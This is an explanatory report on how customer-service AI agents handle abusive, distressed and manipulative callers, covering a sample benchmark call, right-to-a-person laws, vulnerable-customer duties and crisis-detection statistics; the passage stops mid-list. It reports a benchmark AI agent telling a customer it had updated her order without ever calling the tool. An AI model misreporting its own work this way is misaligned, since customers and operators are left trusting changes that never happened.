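# How customer service AI agents should handle abusive, distressed and manipulative callers

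## What these AI agents do and which callers are hard to serve

A customer service AI agent is software, built on a language model, that talks with a company's customers by voice or text and can act on their accounts. Earlier chatbots mostly gave out information. When a customer wanted to move money or change a record, the chatbot passed the request to an employee, who decided whether to allow it. Companies have since begun to connect the software to their own systems. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) describes agents that issue refunds, change account details, book appointments and reset passwords. For most callers, this is just a convenience or a nuisance. The callers who are harder to serve are those who abuse the agent, those in distress or danger, and those who try to manipulate it into giving them money or access to someone else's account.

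Good counts of these AI agents are scarce, and many of the published figures come from firms that sell them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, gives an upper limit on their use: 18% of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% if firms are weighted by the size of their workforce. Some individual services are very large. On the US Social Security Administration's national phone line, self-service handled 13.2 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, while staff handled 22.9 million. Self-service there still includes keypad menus. Its conversational bot answers 74 common questions but does not handle tasks such as resetting passwords, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Gartner (2026), a research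 firm, found no statistically significant change in customers' use of company chatbots since 2022.

### One call, from greeting to address change

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) prints a complete call of just under three minutes. The shop is fictional and a second language model plays the customer through a synthetic voice, but the AI agent is a real product, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash. The caller, Mei Patel, explains over street noise that the 1,000-piece jigsaw she ordered is too hard for her child and she wants the easiest one instead. She also says she may have typed her address wrong. The AI agent talks over her twice before she finishes.

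A voice agent has to turn Patel's voice into a form that a language model can process. In the older design, which *Voice Agents* (2026) traces back to early spoken dialogue systems, separate stages recognize speech, track the conversation, choose the next step, access company records and synthesize speech. Some current products keep a version of that chain, and *MTVA-Bench* (2026) tests the language models inside them on caller speech that may arrive garbled or in fragments. Patel reached a newer, speech-to-speech system, in which one central model takes in audio and produces audio, as *VAmoS Bench* (2026) explains. Callers who use a chat window type their words, so the system can't mishear them.

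Callers who shout, cry or mumble strain an AI agent's speech recognition first. Ray and colleagues tested similar difficulties on simulated retail calls. Averaged over three companies' products, the AI agents completed 55% of tasks when callers had American accents and quiet lines, 51% with background noise and 44% with varied accents. (The products date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may do better.) None of the simulated callers shouted or cried, so the test doesn't show how that affects completion rates. Mishearing callers also makes them angry. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites call-centre research in which recognition failures increased both complaints and demand for a human agent, so AI agents will cause some of the hostility they meet.

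The agent then authenticates the caller, which means establishing that they are the account holder by something they know, have or are. The language model chooses each step, which can be something to say or a call to a tool, a function that reads or changes company records. Twenty-two seconds into the call, the model looks up an email address it has made up, and the lookup fails. Patel does not remember the real address, so she spells out her name and gives her ZIP code, and the tool finds her account a minute into the call.

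The AI agent checked only Patel's name and ZIP code, so a stranger who knew both would have passed and, less than a minute and a half later, heard it read out her street address. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which the system matches the incoming phone number against the bank's records and a tool checks a secret PIN before a caller can activate or block a card. When testers entered wrong PINs, the system refused access and ended the call. That stops some impostors, but it would also cut off a real customer who was too upset to remember the PIN.

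A developer trains the underlying model, and the operator, the company that deploys the AI agent, writes a policy that sets what the model may do at each point. Ray and colleagues print in full the policy they wrote for their retailer. The AI agent must authenticate every caller, even one who supplies a user ID unprompted. It may help only one customer per call and must refuse requests about anybody else. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get a clear yes. It must refuse whatever the policy forbids, and it may transfer a call to a person only when the request falls outside what it is able to do. The policy covers gift cards and exchanges in detail but doesn't mention insults, threats, grief or danger. A real retailer may well write more, but under this policy the model has only its developer's training to go on when a caller says she is afraid to go home.

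An AI agent has to call a tool to change a customer's order or profile. Patel agrees to swap the jigsaw for a 500-piece one. The AI agent goes silent for five seconds, and she moves on to her address. Her profile lists 443 Maple Drive, but she lives at 445, and the AI agent successfully calls the tool to correct it. She asks for the same change on all her orders. The AI agent offers to update one of them, and she agrees. It then tells her it has updated the order, but it never called the tool. Patel thanks it and hangs up. The call required four changes, and the AI agent made only the correction to her profile.

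If a parcel goes to the wrong address, the caller will ring again, angrier and with good reason. *VAmoS Bench* measures whether the call was resolved, including whether the AI agent authenticated the caller, used the right tools in the right order and completed the request. A pleasant voice is no evidence that the agent did any of these. Deceptive callers also want the agent to use its tools, because it can issue a refund or reset a password only by running one.

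The remaining part is the route to an adviser, a human employee who handles customer calls or chats. Moving the call to an adviser is called a handoff. In Dhagat and colleagues' design for a bank, a phrase such as "connect me to a representative" triggers a handoff. The retail policy has no such rule, so on a strict reading, a caller who asks for a person about a routine return should stay with the software. Customers may have a legal right to a person, and 87% of the 3,566 whom Gartner (2026) surveyed called the option essential. Its usefulness also depends on staffing. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that callers who stayed on hold for Social Security staff in September 2025 waited 19 minutes on average, which may be too long for a caller in danger.

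### Abusive, distressed and manipulative callers

Abuse means insults, threats, or sexual or discriminatory remarks aimed at whoever answers. Anger about a problem is not in itself abuse. For example, Lisa Brenner, one of the customers scripted by Ray and colleagues, is clipped and sarcastic, complains that this is her third call in a week, wants a supervisor and is thinking of cancelling, but her script never has her insult anyone. An AI agent that treated her as abusive would be penalising her for complaining.

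Swearing is harder to interpret. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half admitted trying to get round a chatbot. Of those, 44% had yelled "human" or "person" at a phone system. The poll also found that 17% of people had used profanity to get past the AI. Parloa, which sells customer service AI agents, commissioned the poll, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Still, a fair amount of the swearing at these systems is probably a request for a human agent.

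Distress is emotional suffering that affects how a caller can deal with the reason for the call. For example, a widow closing her husband's account may be unable to follow the list of documents. She still wants the account closed, but she needs the agent to go more slowly. A crisis is a sign of immediate danger to the caller or someone else, such as suicidal intent or violence in progress, and the account can then wait. A crisis can be hard to recognize because the caller may first mention it in the middle of an ordinary sentence about a bill.

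Manipulative callers want the AI agent to do something that the policy forbids. Much of what sounds like manipulation is ordinary bargaining, such as asking for a refund after the deadline, pleading hardship or mentioning a competitor's price. These callers are open about what they want, and the company can refuse. It becomes fraud when the caller lies about a fact that the decision depends on, such as whether the parcel arrived or whose account it is. Such lies are a form of social engineering, which means getting access or money by deceiving or pressuring whoever controls it, without breaking the technology. Social engineering can lead to account takeover, where someone gains control of another person's account, as has happened on Instagram.

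Abuse, distress and manipulation are kinds of behaviour, and one caller can show all three within five minutes. In a version of Patel's call, the caller shouts abuse, says that a former partner has been turning up at her door, and demands to know which address the shop has on file. If she is telling the truth, she is a frightened customer who has lost her temper and may be in danger. But she could also be working for the former partner, and faking the fear and the shouting to hurry the AI agent past its checks. Her words could be the same in both cases. An operator that wrote one rule for each type of caller would have trouble here, because choosing the rule depends on whether she is telling the truth, which the agent doesn't know.

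### How an AI agent differs from an adviser

Companies have long experience of such callers, mostly through their human advisers. Those advisers often follow scripts. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes remote gig workers who answered customers' chats by working through decision trees, with set responses and recommended actions for common cases. A language model can follow a decision tree too, but a staff manual also assumes things about its reader that are not true of an AI agent.

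An hour of insults wears a human adviser down, and the effect carries into the next call. Much of the case for letting advisers hang up on abusive callers rests on that harm. An AI agent starts each call afresh, so an operator that applies the same rule to it needs another justification. There may be one if the caller has no business left to settle or a human adviser is about to take over the call. Within a call, however, earlier insults remain in the conversation from which the model produces its next reply.

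An AI agent also applies the same policy on every call, whereas a customer refused by a human adviser can ring back and hope for a more lenient one. Uniform treatment is fairer in that respect, but any gap in the policy affects every call, with no experienced colleague to use their judgement instead. The same policy can still produce different outcomes. When Ray and colleagues ran the same 114 retail calls twice through OpenAI's product under clean conditions, it completed 71% in one run and, going by the pooled figure of 67.5%, about 64% in the other. Some of that difference will come from the simulated callers, which also vary from run to run, but a real caller who tries again may still get a different answer.

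Fraudsters can exploit that variation because they can try an AI agent thousands of times. If a trick works once in a thousand attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% after a thousand tries and 95% after three thousand. Someone trying this on human advisers has to queue for each one, and eventually reaches a person who recognises their voice or has been warned by a colleague. Fraud training for staff relies on these obstacles and on the adviser's sense that something is wrong, and neither protects an AI agent by default. An error rate that would be excellent for an employee can therefore be too high for an AI agent.

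The last difference matters most in a crisis. Neither an AI agent nor most human advisers can reach a caller in person, but an adviser who hears violence on the line can ring the emergency services, fetch a supervisor or call back in an hour. An AI agent can do only what its tools allow, and the retail AI agent's only useful tool for a caller in danger was the transfer. Guidance that tells staff to use their judgement and get help is written for people who have someone nearby to ask.

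Some habits from human practice should carry over to AI agents fairly well, such as checking identity before disclosing anything and reading a change back before making it. But the operator has to decide afresh when the AI agent should keep serving a difficult caller, when it should limit what it will do, and when it should bring in a person. The agent can do more than one of these at once. With the shouting caller who wants to know her address, it could keep discussing the late parcel and decline to read out or change the address while it brings an adviser into the call.

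## What the operator owes callers and staff

The law can limit when an operator may let its AI agent refuse a caller or end a call. Some laws give callers a right to speak to a person, and others require extra care with vulnerable customers. Employment law can also protect the advisers who take over when a call goes badly. The table lists the main rules and their status on 6 December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
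|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | A person on request, normally within three minutes | In force, with a deadline of 28 December 2026 to adapt |
| EU consumer law | A contact channel other than a chatbot | In force |
| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | Human intervention on request, mainly before the contract | Applies since 19 June 2026, through national laws |
| EU AI Act | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
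| EU Digital Fairness Act | Wider consumer protection, reportedly including a right to a person | Proposal |
| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Disclosure of AI, and transfer to a US call centre on request | Bill, apparently not passed |
| California, SB 243 | Safeguards for companion chatbots | In force, but exempts bots used only for customer service |
| UK Consumer Duty | Good outcomes for retail customers of financial firms | In force |
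| Japan, customer harassment law | Measures by employers to protect staff | In force since 1 October 2026 |

### Spain's right to a person

Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) requires companies to let customers deal with a person instead of a machine if they demand it (Article 3.11). Under Article 8, a company may not use answering machines or similar systems as its only form of customer service. If it uses a conversational bot, customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu at any time, including at the start. That person must respond in real time and identify themselves.

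In Spain, callers have the right to decide when to move from the software to a person, so the retail policy that Ray and colleagues wrote would break the rule there. An AI agent may presumably still offer to help first, but if it answers each request for a person with another question about the problem, it denies the caller that right.

The law covers water, energy, passenger transport, postal, telecommunications and financial companies of any size. In other industries, it covers companies that, in the previous year, had at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Companies in the same group are counted together for these thresholds. The same rules apply to companies based abroad that sell to consumers in Spain.

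A company must answer 95% of phone calls "on average" in under three minutes, and must meet 95% of requests for a person in the same time. The wording mixes a percentage with an average, so it isn't clear whether a company could offset long waits on one day with short waits on another. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain why they rang and ask for an adviser, so an AI agent doesn't meet the call-answering target just by picking up instantly. A caller who is unhappy with the adviser can then ask for a supervisor. If the company can't arrange that within three minutes, it may call back later the same working day.

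Article 8 makes no exception for abusive callers. It forbids companies to cut off a call because the wait is long, but that ban doesn't cover ending a call because of threats or insults. Still, an AI agent that hangs up on a caller who has just shouted to speak to a person has probably denied them something the law guarantees. In Spain, it is safer for the agent to stop working on the request, if necessary, and keep the transfer open.

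A company also can't turn people away because they don't have an account. The law's definition of a customer includes people whom a company signed up without their consent and people who still get bills after cancelling. These people have good reason to be angry, and an ordinary account lookup may not find them. But the right to reach a person doesn't entitle callers to get what they ask for, so a suspected impostor can speak to an adviser and still fail the identity check.

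Other parts of the law affect what the AI agent has to do when it refuses something:

- When a company rejects a complaint, it must give full reasons and respond to every point. Generic replies do not count. It must also tell the customer how to take the dispute elsewhere.
- The customer must get a reference number during the call for any complaint, so an AI agent that ends the call early has to supply one first.
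- Callers aged 65 or over and callers with disabilities get priority on the phone line.
- The people who design and manage automated customer service need suitable training, including in serving vulnerable consumers.
- The company bears the burden of proving that it complied. An operator therefore needs a record of when a caller asked for a person and how long the transfer took.

Banks and insurers are partly exempt from Law 10/2025. Their own sector's rules come first, and the law fills the gaps. A handful of its provisions, including those on audits and penalties, don't apply to finance because financial supervisors have their own. The right to speak to a person is not one of these exceptions, so a bank could ignore article 8 only if a sector rule covered the same subject. Telecommunications companies also follow their sector's rules first.

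Companies generally work to a deadline of 28 December 2026, a year after the law took effect, which leaves an operator that isn't ready three weeks to comply. But the law's preamble mentions a six-month adaptation period, which would have ended in June.

### The rest of the EU, and the United States

Most of the EU has no equivalent. The European Commission's review of consumer law found that consumers have no general right to demand human contact, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a law firm's commentary. Existing directives require traders to provide traditional contact details, such as a postal address and telephone number, so a chatbot cannot be the only way to reach a company. But an AI agent can also answer the phone, so a company could probably satisfy these rules while keeping most callers away from its staff.

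The exception is finance. Wilson reported in July 2026, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing EU rules on a right to human assistance. The report presents this as a right for shoppers in general, but the rules are almost certainly those of Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance and not, for example, a dispute with a clothes shop over a parcel. Where a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, the directive entitles the consumer to human intervention before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

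The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied to chatbots since August 2026, as Wery (2026) explains in *Intelligence artificielle*, so people must be told that they are dealing with a machine unless that is obvious. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision, the person can usually have a human review it. Locking somebody out of the account that receives their wages might count as a serious effect, though wrongly refusing a £10 voucher is unlikely to.

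The Digital Fairness Act could fill the wider gap. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian MEP, welcomed a planned right to a human contact person in a press release from her party, SPÖ (2026). Her example was an airline passenger who seeks compensation for a cancelled flight, gets stuck in a chatbot loop and gives up. Reynaud (2026), in *Service client en ligne*, says the right applies when a customer has a dispute with customer service. That would be narrower than the Spanish rule, which also lets a caller with a simple question ask for a person.

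None of this is binding yet. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. The proposed penalties are large enough to give operators reason to plan ahead. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU.

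The proposal may also affect how an AI agent behaves before the handoff, because it would ban ten deceptive designs outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says these include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The ban could cover a chat agent that responds to "cancel my subscription" with a fourth special offer. It is less certain to apply to an ordinary phone call, because it concerns online interfaces.

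In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act on 30 July 2025. According to Gallego's office, the bill would require call centres to disclose their location or their use of AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. Much of the rest is about jobs, and companies that move call centres abroad would go on a public list and lose access to new federal awards. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Operators should not treat it as a duty, although its sponsors come from both parties and a successor bill is fairly likely.

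### Is a right to a person worth the queues?

The right matters most on the calls that software handles worst. An AI agent may have no tool for an unusual problem, or may report a change that it never made, as it did to Mei Patel. A caller who cannot get past the AI agent then has no remedy. The company also has a financial reason not to notice, since it saves money when a customer gives up on a refund. The right would not help much in a case like Patel's if it depended on the AI agent to judge whether the agent had failed.

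The objection is that advisers are expensive and that each caller who asks for one lengthens the queue for everyone else. Gartner forecasts that rules of this kind will increase the number of contacts staff have to handle. The size of that increase shouldn't carry much weight, because Gartner is a consultancy predicting a market it advises, but some increase is plausible given how many customers in its own survey wanted the option.

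By a rough calculation, even a modest increase in callers to staff can make waits much longer. If one in ten of the callers who used self-service on the US Social Security line had insisted on a person instead, staff would have had about 6% more callers. In the simplest model of a queue, with one adviser and calls arriving at random, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the adviser is busy. If that share was 90% before the increase, it rises to about 95%, and ρ/(1 − ρ) goes from 9 to almost 20, so the average wait more than doubles. Waits at a large call centre are much shorter, but they also climb steeply as it approaches capacity.

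The right to speak to a person can harm the callers who need it most. A caller in danger would wait behind hundreds of people who would rather ask a person than software when their parcel is coming. Spain's law deals with this partly by setting a time limit, which forces companies to hire, and partly by giving older and disabled callers priority. Customers will pay some of the cost of hiring.

Giving callers the right to a human agent only for serious matters would be cheaper, but someone would have to decide which matters qualify, and on most calls that would be the AI agent. Callers who are afraid to explain their problem to a machine would be the first to be denied one. The directive on financial services sets such a limit after the contract is concluded, when it grants the right only in "justified cases".

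The operator should probably offer a person to anyone who asks, even where no law requires it, and control the queue in other ways. It can improve the AI agent so that fewer callers want to leave it, move urgent calls forward, and tell callers the expected wait and offer a callback. In Spain, the callback would have to be an extra option, because the law requires an answer in real time. Hiding the option to reach a person is the weakest response to the cost, because callers then learn to shout or swear to get one and are angrier when they reach an adviser.

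### Vulnerable customers

A caller's right to speak to a person depends on the caller asking for one. Duties towards vulnerable customers are broader, because the company has to look for the need itself. In 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and lenders, issued guidance that defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The guidance groups the causes under health, life events such as bereavement, resilience and capability. Having no savings to absorb a financial shock, for example, is low resilience. Many people will therefore be vulnerable at some time, though they may never describe themselves that way.

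The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. It has applied since July 2023 to products still on sale and since July 2024 to those no longer sold. Firms' customer support must meet customers' needs without unreasonable barriers. Firms must also monitor whether some groups, such as vulnerable customers, get worse results than others.

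Suppose a bank's AI agent gives every caller two attempts at a security question and ends the call if both fail. Most customers pass. A widow who can't remember which of two addresses her husband registered fails, rings back and fails again. The AI agent has treated her like everybody else, but the bank may still be in breach of the Duty, because it could have foreseen that a bereaved customer would get stuck there. The bank can keep the security check, but the Duty requires it to give her a way to get through it, which in practice often means an adviser.

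In 2025 the FCA set out its approach to AI, which relies on existing rules rather than a separate rulebook. These rules include the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. Firms therefore know they remain responsible for what an AI agent does, but they get little help with details, such as whether the agent should ask a tearful caller about their health. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI and consumer protection by the end of the year.

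EU consumer law applies a narrower test, which is whether a company's conduct is unfair. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confirms that the existing directive covers aggressive practices before, during and after a transaction, so it applies to customer service calls. Companies are already barred from exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, and from putting up disproportionate barriers when a customer wants to use a contractual right such as cancelling. An AI agent that hears about a death in the family and uses it to sell life insurance would probably break the first rule.

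The proposal would change who counts as vulnerable. The current test refers to infirmity, age or credulity. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new one would cover disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair judgement. That would include many bereaved or frightened callers who have no lasting condition. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation and can come from money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness. A caller worn out by a third call about the same bill might well fall below the proposed threshold. The FCA's definition has no such threshold, which makes it the better guide for designing an AI agent, because the agent can't measure how badly a caller's judgement is impaired.

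California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and to refer users to crisis services. The statute excludes bots used only for customer service, but a shop may lose this exemption if its AI agent chats with lonely customers about their day and remembers it next time. Callers to exempt services may still mention suicide, even though the statute doesn't require their operators to have a procedure for it.

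### Staff who take the call next

Since 1 October 2026, every employer in Japan has had to take measures to protect workers from customer harassment, under a 2025 amendment to the country's main labour policy act. These measures include setting a clear policy, giving workers somewhere to report incidents and supporting those affected.

Customer harassment is conduct that comes from a customer or someone else connected with the business, goes beyond what is socially acceptable given the nature of the work, and harms the worker's working environment. Under the labour ministry's guidelines, a complaint made in an acceptable way is legitimate, even if it is unwelcome. The guidelines set the limit by both the content of the demand and the manner in which the customer makes it, and either can be enough by itself. A customer who politely insists on compensation far beyond anything the contract could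 justify may be harassing staff, and so may one who threatens an adviser over a refund that the company owes.

Considering content and manner separately is useful outside Japan too. When a caller shouts insults about a double charge, the manner is abusive, but the operator still needs to correct the charge. An operator that lets its AI agent close the case because of the insults has used a rule about manner to dismiss a valid claim.

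The Japanese law protects workers, so it gives an operator no reason to end a call when only software hears the insults. The duty begins to matter when the AI agent passes the caller to an adviser, because the employer then knows, or could know from the transcript, that the caller has spent five minutes making threats.

Keeping known abusers with the AI agent permanently would protect staff, but in Spain it would conflict with the caller's right to speak to a person. An operator with customers in both countries can reconcile the two duties by connecting the caller to an adviser, warning the adviser beforehand and letting the adviser end the call if the abuse continues. To be fair to the caller, the AI agent can also explain before the transfer that the adviser may end the call.

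### Limits set by model developers

The law leaves large gaps, especially for callers outside finance and outside Spain, and AI developers' rules fill some of them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants them to behave. An operator can restrict Claude to certain topics, give it a different name and have it decline requests without explanation, but may not turn it against the people it is serving. Several protections remain whatever the operator instructs.

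Some of Claude's protections for users apply whatever the operator instructs, and two of them bear directly on difficult calls. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. When someone's life is at risk, it should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information. Claude should also not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, help with clearly illegal actions against users, or demean users in ways they would not want. If a caller mentions an overdose, the agent is therefore meant to respond even if the operator's policy is "never discuss anything except orders".

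OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, uses a similar hierarchy. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can customise them, but only within limits OpenAI sets.

These documents describe how developers train their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that behavior on every call. The documents also cover only the model, and many operators add other software around it, such as a filter that ends the call when it detects a banned term. If a caller swears while saying she has taken too many pills, that filter could disconnect her before the model replies. The operator has to check the whole system for such cases, including the parts it added.

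## Recognising anger, distress and danger from words and voice

Suppose a caller is arguing with an energy company's AI agent about a bill and says, "I just can't do this any more." She could mean that she is tired of being on hold, that she can't keep up with the payment plan, or that she no longer wants to live. The system has to decide whether to carry on with the bill or stop, based on her words, the sound of her voice and what she said earlier in the call.

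### From speech to action

Most systems start with the text, which is all they have in a chat. On a call, speech recognition produces that text but discards pauses and any shake in the caller's voice. It can also get words wrong, and if it writes "can" for "can't", a warning is lost.

Some systems also compute acoustic features from the recording, such as the pitch and loudness of the voice, the pace of speech and the length of pauses. Angry people often speak higher, louder and faster, while sad people often speak lower, quieter and more slowly. These are loose tendencies, and some people always talk fast. Comparing the caller's voice with how they normally sound would be more useful, but an AI agent has very little time to learn this on a first call.

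The system then has to judge from the words and sounds whether the caller is angry, distressed or in danger. It can use a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled, which might score the caller's sentence 0.3 for crisis on a scale from 0 to 1. Or it can ask a language model, often the one already handling the call, whether the caller seems to be in danger. The language model needs no special training for this, and it can take account of earlier remarks, such as the caller mentioning two minutes ago that she had lost her job.

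A detector gives each call a score, such as 0.3, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system reacts. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of all other calls that it correctly leaves alone. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger, but also flags more people who are only annoyed at being on hold.

The last step is to choose an action, such as slowing down, asking a question, bringing in an adviser or ending the call. Each action should have its own threshold, because disconnecting a caller needlessly can do much more harm than asking a needless question, which takes only a few seconds.

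### Does hearing the voice help?

Speech-to-speech models like the one Mei Patel reached take in audio directly, so they could in principle detect tone that a transcript loses. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using recordings from an AI agent that phones eye patients for routine follow-up. Most of the team works at Ufonia, a London company.

The sample is small, and the team deliberately looked for unhappy patients, searching more than 2,000 calls for low satisfaction ratings and for people who said they didn't want to speak to an automated clinician. Three annotators labelled the patients' turns in six calls, and one of them labelled another 24 calls alone. This produced 714 turns, 140 of them labelled frustrated. Five language models then judged each turn by itself, from the transcript and separately from the audio.

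About 59% of patients' turns with this machine are one or two words long. In one call a patient answers "Some of the time" and sounds frustrated, and in another a patient gives the same answer without sounding frustrated. From the transcript, each of the five models caught only three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word answers. The three annotators, who could listen to the surrounding turns, did much better, and all three agreed on 75% of one-word turns, nearly as often as on long ones.

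Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word answers when given the audio. It also flagged 77 that were not frustrated, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nine and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash caught four, so an operator that upgraded from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash would have lost most of the benefit without noticing.

The gain was even smaller across turns of all lengths. Michael and colleagues score each model by averaging the share of frustrated turns it catches and the share of other turns it correctly clears, so guessing gets 50%. Audio raised the scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models by 3 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.0 to 7.5, so there may be no real gain. The other three models scored between 3.5 and 10.6 points lower with audio than with the transcript. The best scores were around 70%, while a crude classifier that knew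 only how many words the patient had spoken got 57%.

With audio, the 2.5 models improved only when the prompt told them to attend to tone, pacing, pauses and pitch. 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the frustrated one-word answers with that prompt, but only four with a neutral one. So these models don't reliably use vocal cues unless the operator asks them to, and some don't even when asked.

The argument for audio is stronger for the turns that a system dismisses as calm. Of the turns that both 2.5 models confidently judged calm from the transcript, 13.0% were in fact frustrated, compared with 6.9% from audio. That improvement is worthwhile if the system's job is to decide which calls nobody needs to look at. One drawback is that the audio versions cleared far fewer turns, 333 compared with 578, and left the rest for someone to check.

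Training classifiers on the clinical calls didn't solve the problem either. The best one scored 72% overall but missed all 18 frustrated one-word answers in the 24 added calls. Traditional acoustic features also look unpromising for such short answers. The team computed a standard set of 88 features on half-second stretches of speech, about the length of one word, and none were stable.

Laboratory results look better than results on real calls because many come from recordings of actors. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) lists speech emotion papers that give call screening as a motivation, and several of them rely on acted recordings such as IEMOCAP, a widely used American collection. Only 13% of IEMOCAP's utterances are one or two words long, but even after Michael and colleagues matched the lengths, models scored about eight points lower on the real calls. When a vendor advertises an accuracy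 figure, an operator should ask whether it comes from recordings of actors or customers.

It isn't certain how far the clinical findings apply to customer service calls. Someone ringing a shop about a missing parcel probably explains the problem in a few full sentences, then answers the identity questions in one or two words. The study also didn't test fear or suicidal intent, which differ from frustration. Its labels record what listeners heard, and *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotion in customer service conversations, points out that outside labels diverge from people's own reports of their feelings.

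When a caller gives a short answer, the simplest remedy for an operator is probably to prompt a longer one. Giving the models up to six of the patient's earlier turns barely improved detection from text. An open question such as "How has this been for you?" at least gives the caller a chance to put the problem into words that the transcript can capture.

### Why most crisis alarms are false

Even a detector much better than any of these would raise mostly false alarms about crises, because crises are rare. As an illustration, suppose an operator takes 100,000 calls, 200 of which involve a crisis, and its detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The detector flags 180 of the 200 crises, but it also flags 2% of the other 99,800 calls, which is 1,996. Only 180 of the 2,176 flags are right, or about 8%.

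The AI agent then asks each flagged caller a follow-up question, and the system classifies the answers with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the errors at this stage are independent of the earlier ones, 171 real crises and about 100 false flags remain.

| Stage | Crisis calls | Other calls | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 200 | 99,800 | |
| After the detector | 180 | 1,996 | 8% |
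| After the follow-up question | 171 | about 100 | 63% |

Odds show why the follow-up raises the probability of a crisis so much. Before any flag, the odds of a crisis are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.90/0.02 = 45. That is strong evidence, but crises are so rare that the odds are still only 45 to 499, a probability of 8%. A positive follow-up multiplies the odds by another 0.95/0.05 = 19, to 855 to 499, or 63%. A single detector with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9% to reach 63%.

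How sure the AI agent needs to be that a caller is in crisis depends on the action it is considering. Let *C* be the harm done by acting when there is no crisis, and *M* the harm done by failing to act when there is one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis is above *C*/(*C* + *M*). If missing a crisis is 200 times as bad as asking a needless question, the agent should ask whenever the probability exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A needless transfer does more harm because it takes an adviser away from somebody else. If missing a crisis is only ten times as bad as that, the agent should transfer the call when the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With these made-up ratios, an 8% probability is enough to ask a question but not quite enough to transfer the call.

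People will disagree about how bad each mistake is, and an operator with plenty of advisers could reasonably transfer sooner. But the order of the actions doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The AI agent should ask a question when the signal is weak and transfer the call when it is stronger. "I've taken all my tablets" is a strong signal by itself, so the agent shouldn't wait for a score to confirm it.

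The case against accusing callers of deception is stronger, partly because fraud is rare on most lines. A system that flags nervous voices as deceptive will therefore mostly flag honest people. A question such as "Can you tell me what happened to the parcel?" is little trouble for an honest caller, but an accusation may make them angry. Spotting a cloned voice is a separate problem that belongs with checking identity.

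The follow-up question also misses some callers in danger. In the example, the detector misses 20 of the 200 crises and the follow-up wrongly clears nine more, so together they miss 29. Some callers will say they're fine because they are ashamed, or because the person they fear is in the room. The AI agent therefore shouldn't treat a "no" as final for the rest of the call, and a caller whom no detector has flagged should still be able to reach a person by asking.

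### Which callers the system misreads

The 98% in the example is an average, and the figure will be much worse for some callers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) raise serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express an emotion the same way.

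Accents and dialects cause problems at the first step, speech recognition. Varied accents lowered completion rates in the simulated retail calls that Ray and colleagues ran, though misheard words are only one possible reason. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured recognition directly and found that five large companies' systems got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognition has improved since then, but any remaining gap will affect detectors that rely on transcripts.

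Other callers have their words transcribed correctly and still give the wrong impression:

- A second-language speaker may leave out the phrases that soften a request. "You give me refund now" can be an ordinary question from someone with a limited vocabulary.
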